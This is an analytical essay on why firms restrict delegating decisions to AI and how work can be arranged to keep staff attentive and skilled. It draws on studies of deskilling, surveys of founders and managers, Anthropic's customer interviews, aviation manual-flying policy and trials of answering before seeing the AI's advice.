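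### How fast does skill fade, and does it come back?

The studies suggest that well-practised physical skills last longest. People seem more likely to lose the ability to recall steps they rarely use, keep track of a changing situation or work out why something is wrong. Mengelkoch and colleagues found a clear decline in such skills after four months without flying. People who work with AI usually still get some practice, so their skills should fade more slowly.

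The Polish doctors used AI for 53% of the later examinations. If the detection rate measures skill, and lost ability explains the whole fall of about a fifth in three months, Caosun and Aral's model requires a speed of learning and forgetting, κ, of at least 2 a year. That is about seven times the value in the earlier example, and seems very fast for such experienced people. This is another reason to suspect that attention, habit or differences between patients explain much of the fall.

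The model assumes that people relearn as fast as they forget, so at that speed the doctors would regain half of any lost skill within about four months of giving up the AI. But Caosun and Aral report that their main results also hold when the two speeds differ, so the model gives no reason to expect a quick recovery in practice.

Losses may be greater after many years of relying on automation. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team looked at accountants who had relied on an automated system, one that did not use AI, for more than a decade. When they no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This looks more like lost ability than low effort, and it affected ordinary work as well as rare emergencies. The article also presents Shen and Tamkin's trial as evidence that AI erodes software engineers'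 skills, but that trial was about never-skilling, which means failing to acquire a skill in the first place.

There is little evidence on whether lost skill returns. The Norwegian doctors did about as well after giving up AI as they had before, but nobody established that they had lost any skill in the meantime, so their results don't show recovery. To measure relearning, researchers would need to find people whose unaided performance had fallen, give them regular practice without AI and record how long they took to reach their old level. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot on a single day, and Ehsan and colleagues studied staff who were still using the AI, so neither study shows whether regaining a lost skill would take days of practice or months.

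## Do organisations in fact hold back delegation, and is skill the reason?

A firm has a reason not to delegate some decisions to AI if doing so may lead its staff to stop investigating or lose skills it will need later. Recent surveys and interviews show that many firms are reluctant to let AI work alone, but also suggest several other reasons for that reluctance.

### What would founders hand over?

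Founders of small firms are a useful group to study because they can usually decide how their firms use AI. Colaiacovo and Koning (2026), in *Delegating to AI*, surveyed 199 founders of North American technology start-ups with 16 employees on average. Two-thirds of the firms sold something that included generative AI, so probably few of these founders were hostile to the technology.

The founders estimated how often AI could handle customer-service enquiries as well as a skilled person. They then gave a separate probability that they would delegate the work to each of three arrangements, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

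| Who handles the enquiries | Average probability of delegating |
|---|---|
| A person working with AI | 74.2% |
| A person alone | 42.2% |
| AI alone | 39.3% |

The founders clearly preferred combining people and AI, but their answers don't show who would make the final decision. The person might approve every reply, or only handle the enquiries that the AI passes on.

Colaiacovo and Koning also randomly gave each founder either optimistic or pessimistic information about how well AI performs in customer service. Founders who got the optimistic version rated the AI's performance about 5 percentage points higher than the others and were about 4 points more willing to let AI do the work alone. If the information worked only by changing beliefs about performance, a founder whose rating rose by 25 points would become about 20 points more willing to delegate. Founders therefore do respond to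 reliability, as a firm should under the authority model.

But among founders who all thought the AI matched a skilled person on about half of enquiries, some were far more willing than others to let it work alone. Beliefs about the AI's performance explained less than half of the variation in willingness to delegate, even after founders had seen the new information.

Colaiacovo and Koning's experiment can't show whether concern about staff effort explains the rest, because they randomised what founders heard about the AI and not what they expected of their staff. In Athey and colleagues' model, the reliability at which the AI should take over depends on how far the employee's interests differ from the firm's, so two firms with equally reliable AI can rightly make different choices. But founders may also differ in how much they fear an embarrassing reply, or in how they use a probability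 scale.

The incentive motive is also unlikely to apply in customer service. A support worker probably has little personal stake in how the firm answers a question about a late parcel, so the firm could motivate them with a bonus instead of the right to decide.

Some firms may also delegate little to AI because nobody has reorganised the work, rather than because anybody decided to restrict it. On average, the founders using AI thought they would need 55% more employees to do the same work without it, but the median answer was 17% and the most common was zero. Founders who had deliberately built AI into their firm's workflows gave an average of 91%, compared with 24% for those whose staff used it informally. These are founders' guesses, and the two groups of firms may differ in other ways.

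### Managers who hold AI back

In larger firms, the people who want to delegate more to AI may not control whether it happens. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, apply Aghion and Tirole's idea of real authority to middle managers, who can slow or stall a technology that senior executives want. They cite an older example from Pakistan, where football factory workers misinformed owners about a technology that would have cut costs, and few factories adopted it.

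Merritt and colleagues ran an experiment with about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each manager watched one of three two-minute videos, chosen at random. The first gave neutral facts about AI companies, the second summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, and the third summarised evidence that it displaces workers. The managers then said how likely they were to adopt AI, to argue for it at work, and to hire or lay off staff.

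The productivity video had no clear effect on average, probably because most managers already believed its message. Over 70% had been positive about AI before watching. The displacement video had a large effect. About two-thirds of the managers who saw it were less inclined to adopt or promote AI than the average manager who saw the neutral video. If it had made no difference, the share would have been about half.

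So managers may hold AI back for reasons unrelated to how well it works. They do not seem to have wanted to use people instead, because 58% of those who saw the displacement video also fell below the neutral group's average on plans for staffing. A preference for people should have kept those plans steady or raised them. Merritt and colleagues think managers reacted by trying to keep things as they were. The effects were largest among managers who had expected to hire.

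Lower expected benefits and higher perceived risks explained the drop in enthusiasm for AI about equally. Merritt and colleagues also list productivity, disruption, ethics and employee welfare among the beliefs they measured, but not staff effort or skill, although a manager worried about either could have reported it as a risk. The experiment recorded only what managers intended shortly after watching a video, and its participants came from an online panel whose members tend to be comfortable with digital tools.

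In the incentive argument, the principal restricts the AI because the agent would put in less effort with it. But a middle manager who stalls an AI project may be an agent acting against the principal's wishes to protect their own position or their team's. The firm delegates little to AI in both cases, so low delegation alone doesn't show that the firm chose it.

### Firms that delegate widely but keep people checking

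Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, held 66 interviews at 58 companies for *Working with AI* (2026). Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising work around it.

Anthropic has an interest in the findings because it sells Claude. All 58 companies were customers, and a firm that keeps AI out of its decisions is less likely to be one, so the interviews probably understate how often firms hold back. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose companies for their range and not to represent the whole economy. The evidence for benefits comes mostly from what interviewees said about their own firms.

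The main obstacles these firms described concerned human attention. AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech article on the interviews, gives counts that the news site The Decoder took from Anthropic's chart. There were 49 mentions of too much AI output to check, 43 of staff resistance, 42 of the need for expert checking and testing, 13 of sceptical customers and four of regulation. In about 5% of uses, checking took up all the time the AI had saved.

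These firms wanted more checking than their staff had time to do, which limits how much AI they can use. In the authority model, by contrast, staff have time to investigate but too little reason to. One company seems to have faced both problems. According to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's report *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), the company had an AI compare applications with its policies and pass the results to human reviewers. It hoped each reviewer would handle twice as many cases, which would let it cut the next year's planned hiring of reviewers by over 90%. The reviewers resisted. A manager asked how the company could motivate people to do twice the work even if they were able to, and the company considered giving them gift cards.

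Some of the reviewers already finished a case in two minutes while others took more than ten, according to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The fast reviewers may have been better at the job, or they may have been approving the AI's analysis without reading much of it. A company that rewards speed would reward both. Of the reported cases, this one comes closest to the incentive problem, and the company responded by considering a payment. Already having the final check hadn't made the reviewers willing to do more cases.

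A developer at a law firm took less than a week to build an AI system that let lawyers check for conflicts of interest by asking in ordinary language. The new process moved complicated cases from the lawyers to the staff who handle conflict checks. Those staff objected, and the firm withdrew the system and went back to its old process. An outsider who knew only that the firm had returned the work to people could easily have mistaken this for a decision about skill or effort.

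### How much control do the supervisors have?

Anthropic's figures suggest that it delegates more than most firms. In a securities filing in October 2026, it reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a post in September, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. Anthropic based the 26% on ratings by its own models, and it had a commercial reason to present Claude as capable. The code figure also doesn't measure who decided what to build or whether to use the code.

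Supervision at this scale leaves little time for each piece of work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produced. Employees spent about 22% of their time managing AI agents, according to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Even if they had spent all of that time reading, they would have read less than half of the output.

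These employees are like the overloaded superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, except that AI agents don't need encouragement to take initiative. An employee who oversees too many agents therefore loses control without getting more effort from them.

People may have little influence even when they are closely involved in the work. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. When an analyst had to make a judgement call, the researchers randomly chose which option the AI would favour. The analysts went with that option 86% of the time. They would have done so about half the time if there were two equally attractive options and the AI had no influence.

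Such questions often have more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts weren't necessarily making mistakes. But the AI largely determined which answer they gave, even though they were free to choose another. A survey that asked only who had the final say would have counted the analysts as the decision-makers, so firms may appear to restrict delegation more than they do. This result is also a problem for the incentive argument, because a firm that keeps a person in charge to get independent judgement may not get much of it.

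### Do firms restrict automation to protect skill?

Aviation has the clearest examples of organisations recommending that people sometimes use less automation to preserve their skills. In a 2013 safety alert called *Manual Flight Operations*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that continuous use of automated flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble. It encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, including on ordinary flights when the workload is low.

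The advice came from a regulator, and not all airlines had reached the same conclusion on their own. When Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed landing at San Francisco in 2013, the airline's policy emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and recommended that Asiana allow more manual flying so that its pilots could stay proficient. An airline bears much of the cost of a crash, but it may still underestimate a risk that grows slowly and seldom causes an accident.

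It is also hard to know how far airlines follow such advice. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Flying by hand may not practise some of the skills most at risk, which in Casner and colleagues' tests were navigation and fault diagnosis.

Manual flying policies resemble the decision in Singh and colleagues' model, where a firm accepts slightly worse results on some days so that people can take over when the system fails. They fit the authority model less well, because the captain is in command whether the autopilot is on or off. Practice also does little harm if pilots fly manually only in good conditions, whereas a lender that let officers practise on real applications might lose money on each bad decision.

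Outside aviation, the known examples mostly involve people at the start of their careers. Shell requires early-career staff to frame a problem before they use AI on it. One law firm Anthropic interviewed found that AI could write first drafts of some legal documents, but worried that junior lawyers who had never written such drafts would be unable to judge them. The firm now has junior and senior lawyers review and revise the AI's drafts together, 虎嗅网 reports.

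Both organisations changed the work to protect skill, which supports the claim that skill can affect how firms use AI. Shell's rule delays the AI's contribution, and the law firm lets AI write the drafts while juniors practise reviewing them. But neither organisation withholds the final decision from a more reliable AI. The law firm may also be protecting the wrong skill, if lawyers learn to recognise a good document partly by writing bad ones.

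Concern about skill seems much more common than action to protect it. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of some 70 executives, about half saw skills eroding, but only about one firm in ten had a plan to deal with it, which is about seven firms if each executive spoke for one. The group may sell such plans, which would give it an interest in finding firms unprepared. Executives may also be no better at noticing lost skills than the students who misjudged what they had learned with AI.

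Anthropic's own staff expressed similar worries when the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 people in depth (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that their concerns included skill atrophy. A year later, Claude was writing nearly all of the company's code. The company may have taken other steps to protect skill, but the concern evidently didn't stop it from delegating more.

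Hiring also provides some evidence, because a firm that wanted to build skill for the future would try to keep recruiting juniors. Two-thirds of the firms Anthropic interviewed said they were hiring less because of AI. At Anthropic itself, the share of technical recruits who were entry-level fell from nearly 30% to 9% after March 2025, according to Bot Mutiny. Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers there had begun to give more weight to autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. A company that many people want to join can hire people whose judgement other employers have developed, much like the firm in Singh and colleagues' example that trains nobody and recruits from its rival.

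Anthropic attributes the fall in junior hiring to AI, but it published its report ahead of a possible stock market listing, which the Guardian said could come as soon as November. The newspaper quoted researchers who questioned the motives behind the report and its framing. The hiring figures also fit a firm that values skill but expects AI to replace that skill before today's recruits become senior.

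Law firms face the same choice. In the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The training crisis*, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins argue that AI takes over the work that used to train junior lawyers, and that every type of organisation in the market is using up the supply of skill the profession needs. They do not measure what firms do. If they are right, firms have a collective reason to restrict AI, but few act on it alone, as Becker's theory of general skills would predict.

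### How strong are the other reasons?

Where legal duties apply, they are a simple explanation for limits on delegation, because a bank that must let a person override its AI has no choice. The EU's AI Act makes firms' motives harder to interpret. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can intervene and can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, so a firm that trains its supervisors to stay alert may be complying with the law or pursuing its own interests. These duties don't yet apply, however, and they can't explain much of what American firms do. Regulation was the least common obstacle counted in Anthropic's interviews, though firms that had dropped a plan early on legal grounds may not have thought of regulation as an obstacle.

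A firm that requires human approval mainly to have someone to blame needs only a signature, so it has little reason to limit how many cases each person approves or to check whether approvals are careful. A firm that wants effort has more reason to do both, because it needs the person to read the file. Anthropic's interviewees complained a good deal about the burden of checking, which suggests that many of them did want to find errors. One investment chief, for example, discovered that an AI's financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions.

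Restrictions motivated by security should mostly limit what the AI can reach, such as the lender's money, and need not give the officer any more authority over the choice of applicant. To distinguish this motive from the incentive motive, a researcher would need to know which step of the process the firm had kept for people.

Cost can hold back delegation even when an AI does its own part of a job cheaply. One equipment manufacturer found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but dropped the plan because it had no support staff who spoke them. Checking the AI's work is another cost, and it can lead a firm to delegate less even if the checkers are conscientious.

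Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) reports that Klarna, a payments company that had set out to replace much of its workforce with AI, hired more support staff in 2025 because customers wanted the option of talking to a real person. The reason given has nothing to do with its employees' effort or skill, though people sometimes have cases like this in mind when they say that firms are retreating from AI. The founders whom Colaiacovo and Koning surveyed may also have been thinking of customers, since they were asked about customer service.

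Some firms don't delegate certain decisions to AI because they think people make them better. A chief technology officer told Anthropic's interviewers that Claude was a terrible product manager, because deciding which features matter depends on taste. If that is correct, the firm isn't withholding the decision from a more reliable AI.

Several of these reasons can apply to the same decision. A lender might keep its officers because the law requires it, then find that they also investigate more carefully. That incentive effect would be real but wouldn't explain why the lender kept them.

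### What would show that effort or skill is the reason?

Each motive suggests where firms would restrict AI and what would lead them to lift the restrictions. The last two rows follow from the models of effort and skill.

| Reason for restriction | Where it should be strongest | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Decisions that the law covers | A change in the law |
| Liability | Decisions that often lead to claims | Someone else accepting the liability |
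| Security | AI with access to money or private data | Better control over access |
| Cost | Rare decisions that need a lot of preparation | Cheaper AI or cheaper checking |
| Customers | Work that customers see | Customers who are happy with AI |
| Effort | Work where staff care about the choice and the firm can't observe their effort | AI that almost never fails, or a good way to pay for effort |
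| Skill | Tasks that train juniors, or that people must do when the AI fails | AI that almost never fails, or a ready supply of skilled recruits |

A researcher could test the effort motive with an experiment similar to the one on founders. Managers would read about an AI that makes better lending decisions than their officers and that the firm could lawfully use at little cost. Half of the managers, chosen at random, would also read that officers investigate far less when the AI has the final say. The other half would read that officers investigate just as much. If the first group left more decisions with the officers than the second did, expected effort must have influenced them. The same design could test the skill motive by varying whether managers read that officers lose the ability to judge loans.

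Such an experiment would show only that managers can respond to the argument after hearing it. To find out whether it influences real decisions, researchers would need records from firms as their AI improved. A lender that cared about its officers' effort should leave decisions with them until the AI reached the break-even point (87.5% in the earlier example). A lender that was only obeying the law would keep its officers in charge beyond that point.

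The lender's treatment of its officers' decisions would also help show whether it wants their effort or only their signatures. A lender that wants their effort has to avoid overruling them, even when the AI disagrees and is probably right, and might hide the AI's recommendations from managers. It would have no reason to do either if it wanted only signatures.

Internal documents might record why a firm restricted delegation, especially if the firm weighed a loss of accuracy now against effort or skill later. Public statements are less useful, because a firm that keeps people in charge because its AI makes too many mistakes may prefer to say that it values human judgement. A firm that has removed most of its people may say the same about those who remain.

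None of the studies described here provides this evidence for the effort motive. Colaiacovo and Koning varied what founders heard about AI's performance, Merritt and colleagues varied what managers heard about jobs and productivity, and Anthropic's researchers interviewed firms that had already chosen to use its AI. The aviation guidance and Shell's rule are better evidence for the skill motive, because they restrict people's use of automation so that they get practice, but neither takes the final decision away from a more reliable system.

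A firm that gives up profit by leaving decisions with people is not necessarily doing so to preserve skill. The lender in Zhejiang gave up profit this way in 2024, but it had brought its officers back to help the business grow.

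## Can work be arranged to keep effort and skill while the AI does more?

A firm that wants attentive and skilled staff can change how they work with the AI instead of leaving the final decision with them. Singh and colleagues list several ways to do this, taken from a short article by Keren, Desai and West (2026) in the medical journal *JAMA*. Institutions can create settings without AI, require people to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they may use AI, widen access in stages, or make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. A firm can also have staff practise on simulated cases, or give them some cases to handle completely instead of having them check the AI's work on every case.

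Good trials exist for only one method, which is having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The case for the other methods rests mostly on models, professional advice and studies designed for other purposes.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A loan officer who has to record a decision before seeing the AI's cannot copy it. If the two decisions differ, the officer has a reason to look at the file again. Shell's rule that early-career staff frame a problem before using AI works similarly.

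*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this order with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read about classroom problems and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, each from four options. An answer was correct only if both choices matched an expert panel's. One group answered, saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise. Another group saw the recommendation first. Half of the 12 recommendations were deliberately wrong.

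| | Answered first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied a wrong recommendation in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |

Answering before seeing the AI's advice protected people when the advice was bad, and the small difference when it was right could easily be due to chance. Answering first didn't take longer either, although the group that saw the AI's advice first also had an extra prompt to reread the problem.

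The benefit of answering first depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the averages in the table applied to any AI, answering first would add 2.4 percentage points to accuracy with an AI that is right 80% of the time, and subtract 0.8 points with one that is right 99% of the time. The break-even point would be about 94%, but this is very uncertain because we can't tell from the trial whether answering first does any harm when the AI is right.

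The effect on skill is also unclear. Two weeks later, participants attempted six new problems without AI. Those who had answered first got 47.2% right, those who had seen the AI first got 40.8%, and a third group that never had AI got 45.2%. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance.

Answering before seeing the AI's opinion worked less well in medicine. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors diagnosed up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. The gap between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient.

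One possible reason is that the doctors' answers influenced the AI. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI together with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, but in 48% of sampled cases its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's. When it couldn't see the doctor's answers, its diagnoses included all three in only 3% of cases. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

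Methods that force people to think don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three such methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

### Will busy people really answer first?

In Everett and colleagues' trial, six of the 43 doctors who had to answer before consulting the AI did not always follow the procedure. Some pasted in the case without their own answers. This happened in a one-hour session with a researcher available to help, so compliance could be worse on a crowded ward. With those six doctors excluded, answering first took 92 seconds (about 15%) longer per case than starting with the AI.

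Other studies give different estimates of how much time it adds to decide before seeing the AI's advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found that 19 veterinary radiologists took no longer when they had to make a provisional decision first. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on finding nodules in lung scans, estimates that reading each scan unaided before seeing the AI's marks adds 78 seconds, while seeing the marks immediately saves 11. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. Its argument that reading unaided first preserves radiologists' skill is plausible, but reading times are not evidence for it.

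People may also dislike the extra step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the methods that best reduce overreliance often strike people as frustrating or cumbersome. A tired officer could satisfy the rule by entering the first answer that comes to mind.

The firm can discourage this by paying for correct first answers, since it now has a record of what each officer thought before seeing the AI's answer. This is much cheaper than paying for correct final answers. Suppose an officer who investigates is right 85% of the time and one who guesses is right 50% of the time. If investigating costs the officer *c*, a bonus of *c*/(0.85 − 0.50), or about 2.9*c*, for each correct first answer is enough to cover that cost. This bonus stays the same however reliable the AI is, whereas a bonus for correct final answers would have to reach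 100*c* with a 99% reliable AI. The firm still has to find out which first answers were right. If it judges them against the AI's answers, officers will learn to predict the AI and have no reason to look for its mistakes.

### Keeping some cases free of AI

A firm could instead have people do a fixed share of their cases, or one day's work a week, without AI. In Caosun and Aral's model, an officer who does a tenth of the work without AI eventually keeps only a tenth of their potential skill. Real skills may need less practice than the model implies, but no trial seems to have compared different shares.

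Two of the colonoscopy studies come closest to testing this, because the doctors kept switching between working with AI and without it. The Polish results suggest that doing nearly half the work unaided might not be enough to keep skill, while the three-year study by Okumura's team suggests it might be.

Several organisations recommend periods of work without AI. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, calls for periodic "AI-off" practice. Partners at Boston Consulting Group suggest days without AI, which they compare to maths tests without a calculator, according to Лубнина (2026), in *«Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников»*. The chief executive of the software company htmx has made one AI-free day a week compulsory, according to the website No AI Fridays. None of these proposals comes with a test of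 its effect on skill.

The harm to clients when professionals practise without AI is easier to estimate. *Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 20% in relative terms. If doctors find adenomas in 30 of every 100 patients without AI, they would find them in 36 with it. Doctors who worked without AI to keep up their skills would therefore find adenomas in six fewer patients per 100.

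Patients may lose the most when the doctors who most need practice work without AI. In the trial by Pedersen and colleagues, only the less experienced doctors clearly benefited from AI, so patients would lose little if an experienced doctor worked without it, but more if a trainee did.

The time of day may matter too. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a hospital in Montreal. In a doctor's first three examinations of the day, adenoma detection was 49.9% with AI and 39.4% without. In later examinations it was 39.9% with AI and 40.9% without, perhaps because doctors had tired of the AI's alerts. If other hospitals find the same pattern, they could schedule unaided examinations later in the day and patients would lose very little. But this was a secondary analysis of data from one hospital, and later patients may have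 differed from earlier ones.

Compliance depends partly on who controls the AI. A firm can turn off its own tools on Fridays, but staff can still use a private account. They can also leave their hardest work until Monday, and would then practise mostly on easy tasks.

### Access only after enough unaided cases

Requiring recruits to complete a minimum number of cases without AI protects them from never-skilling, because they have to learn the job before they can delegate it. The requirement does little to prevent deskilling later, because people can hand over all their work to the AI once they qualify.

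AUPO's *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026) summarises a pilot study of software that writes notes for doctors in specialist training. The researchers propose that trainees master note-writing before they use the software, and then edit every draft it produces. Their concern is that doctors work out what is wrong with a patient partly by writing the notes. The summary reports no test of whether this approach protects clinical reasoning.

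Pedersen and colleagues' trial offers a little indirect evidence. It required every doctor to have done at least 100 colonoscopies before joining, and the less experienced doctors showed no loss of skill after they stopped using AI. But the trial had no comparison group of doctors who had used AI from their first examination, and three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

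Suppose a bank requires 200 unaided decisions from each recruit. If recruits are right 75% of the time and the AI 95%, the requirement leads to about 40 extra mistakes per recruit. Each recruit has to meet the requirement only once, so it is easier to justify when staff stay for a long time. Recruits can't skip it on a busy day if the bank's software enforces it, though they could still consult an AI elsewhere.

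### Practising on simulated cases

Simulation lets people practise without putting a client at risk, and lets a firm choose what they practise, including cases where the AI is confidently wrong or unavailable. According to The Hospitalist's *Curriculum and educational implications of AI*, early work suggests that AI-generated cases can give trainee doctors more practice and fill gaps in their experience. AI can also act as a tutor, as MIT professor Eric So recommends in Stackpole's *‘AI gravity’ is pulling you toward dependency*. The guarded mathematics tutor gives this some support because it prevented most of the harm to learning, although it did not clearly improve exam scores.

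A lender could have its loan officers practise on old applications. An officer might judge 50 in a day and find out immediately which borrowers repaid. But the lender would know the outcome only for loans it had granted, so officers would get no practice at spotting good applicants it had wrongly refused.

The main drawback is the time training takes. Half a day a month is about 2.5% of working time, and training is easy to postpone when work is busy. Infrequent sessions may also not be enough, since pilots in the 1971 study had forgotten many procedures after four months without flying. The content of the training matters too. The airline pilots who practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better when they met unfamiliar faults.

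Some office programmes train general mental fitness instead of job skills. Fortune's *The tech attention crisis has hit the workplace* (2026) reports that ServiceNow, a software company, offers staff "mind gyms" with short exercises for focus and critical thinking. Dropbox is considering puzzles and memory exercises, and the property firm Fischer reported better focus and creativity after a three-month pilot, Лубнина writes. Such exercises may improve concentration, but they don't give a loan officer practice at judging loans.

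### Giving people whole cases instead of checks

People who only check an AI's work may be poor at finding its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

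A firm could instead let the AI handle some cases alone and give the others to people without an AI answer. The authority model shows when this would raise the firm's earnings. In the earlier example, the AI finds the right loan 80% of the time on average, and the firm earns 0.848 when officers have the decision right. Suppose the firm can recognise a difficult fifth of cases, where the AI succeeds only 20% of the time, compared with 95% on the rest. If the AI decides the easy cases and officers handle the difficult ones unaided, the firm earns about 0.952 on easy cases and 0.72 on difficult ones, an average of 0.905. Officers also make their full effort of 0.8 on each difficult case, because no AI will overrule them or do the work for them.

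This gain depends on sorting the cases well. If the firm gave officers a random fifth of cases and left the rest to the AI, it would earn only about 0.807. Sorting would mean that officers stopped seeing easy cases, so recruits would have nothing simple to learn on unless the firm set some aside.

Dai and Singh (2025), as summarised by Singh and colleagues, use a model to suggest a mixed arrangement for doctors who tend to follow the AI's opinion too closely. The AI would act as a gatekeeper for low-risk patients and give a second opinion on high-risk ones, so the doctor would make the first assessment where mistakes are most serious.

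People who choose for themselves when to use AI may divide the work differently. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya used an AI mainly for difficult or unclear cases and often skipped it for familiar ones. This keeps them in practice on common illnesses and lets patients with unusual ones benefit from the AI, but it gives the clinicians little unaided practice on hard diagnoses. They also switched almost entirely from the AI's comprehensive option to the summary, which suggests that busy staff will avoid options that give them more to read.

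People can also work through a case with the AI instead of only checking its output. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), participants prepared for a negotiation using 15 documents. Those who built their analysis step by step with an AI considered a broad range of issues and found the work less effortful than those who received a completed AI analysis. A firm might therefore keep people more involved without making their work harder, but involvement in one exercise doesn't show that they will negotiate better without the AI.

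### What if clients are better off without human practice?

In an August 2026 *JAMA* article, the investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and others argue that AI already outperforms doctors at diagnosing, prescribing and managing chronic disease. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that they think keeping people involved may ultimately make care worse. Practising doctors sharply disagree, and at least two of the article's authors may have a financial interest in medical AI. But if the article is right, patients get worse care in every case a doctor handles without AI.

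Having officers do some cases unaided could still be justified if the practice prevents enough mistakes when the AI is unavailable. Suppose officers in practice are right 85% of the time, officers out of practice 60% and the AI 95%. If officers do 10% of cases unaided to stay in practice, the lender makes about one extra mistake per 100 cases while the AI is working. Practice prevents more mistakes than it causes only if the AI is unavailable for more than about 4% of cases. If the AI improves to 99%, this threshold rises to about 5%, although a better AI will probably also have fewer outages. The threshold would be much lower if mistakes during an outage were far more serious than ordinary ones.

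Having the officer answer first can avoid this drawback if the AI makes the final decision. The officer still gets practice by judging the loan and then studying any difference from the AI's decision, which is the one the client receives. But an officer whose answer never affects the outcome has little reason to take care over it, so the firm would have to reward good first answers. Both this arrangement and simulation can continue however good the AI becomes, if the firm is willing to pay for the time.

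Clients may also prefer a person to think before consulting AI. In one experiment in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people reacted less favourably to doctors who used AI for diagnosis, but not when the doctor formed an independent opinion before looking at the AI's. Participants' willingness to follow the doctor's advice varied much less.
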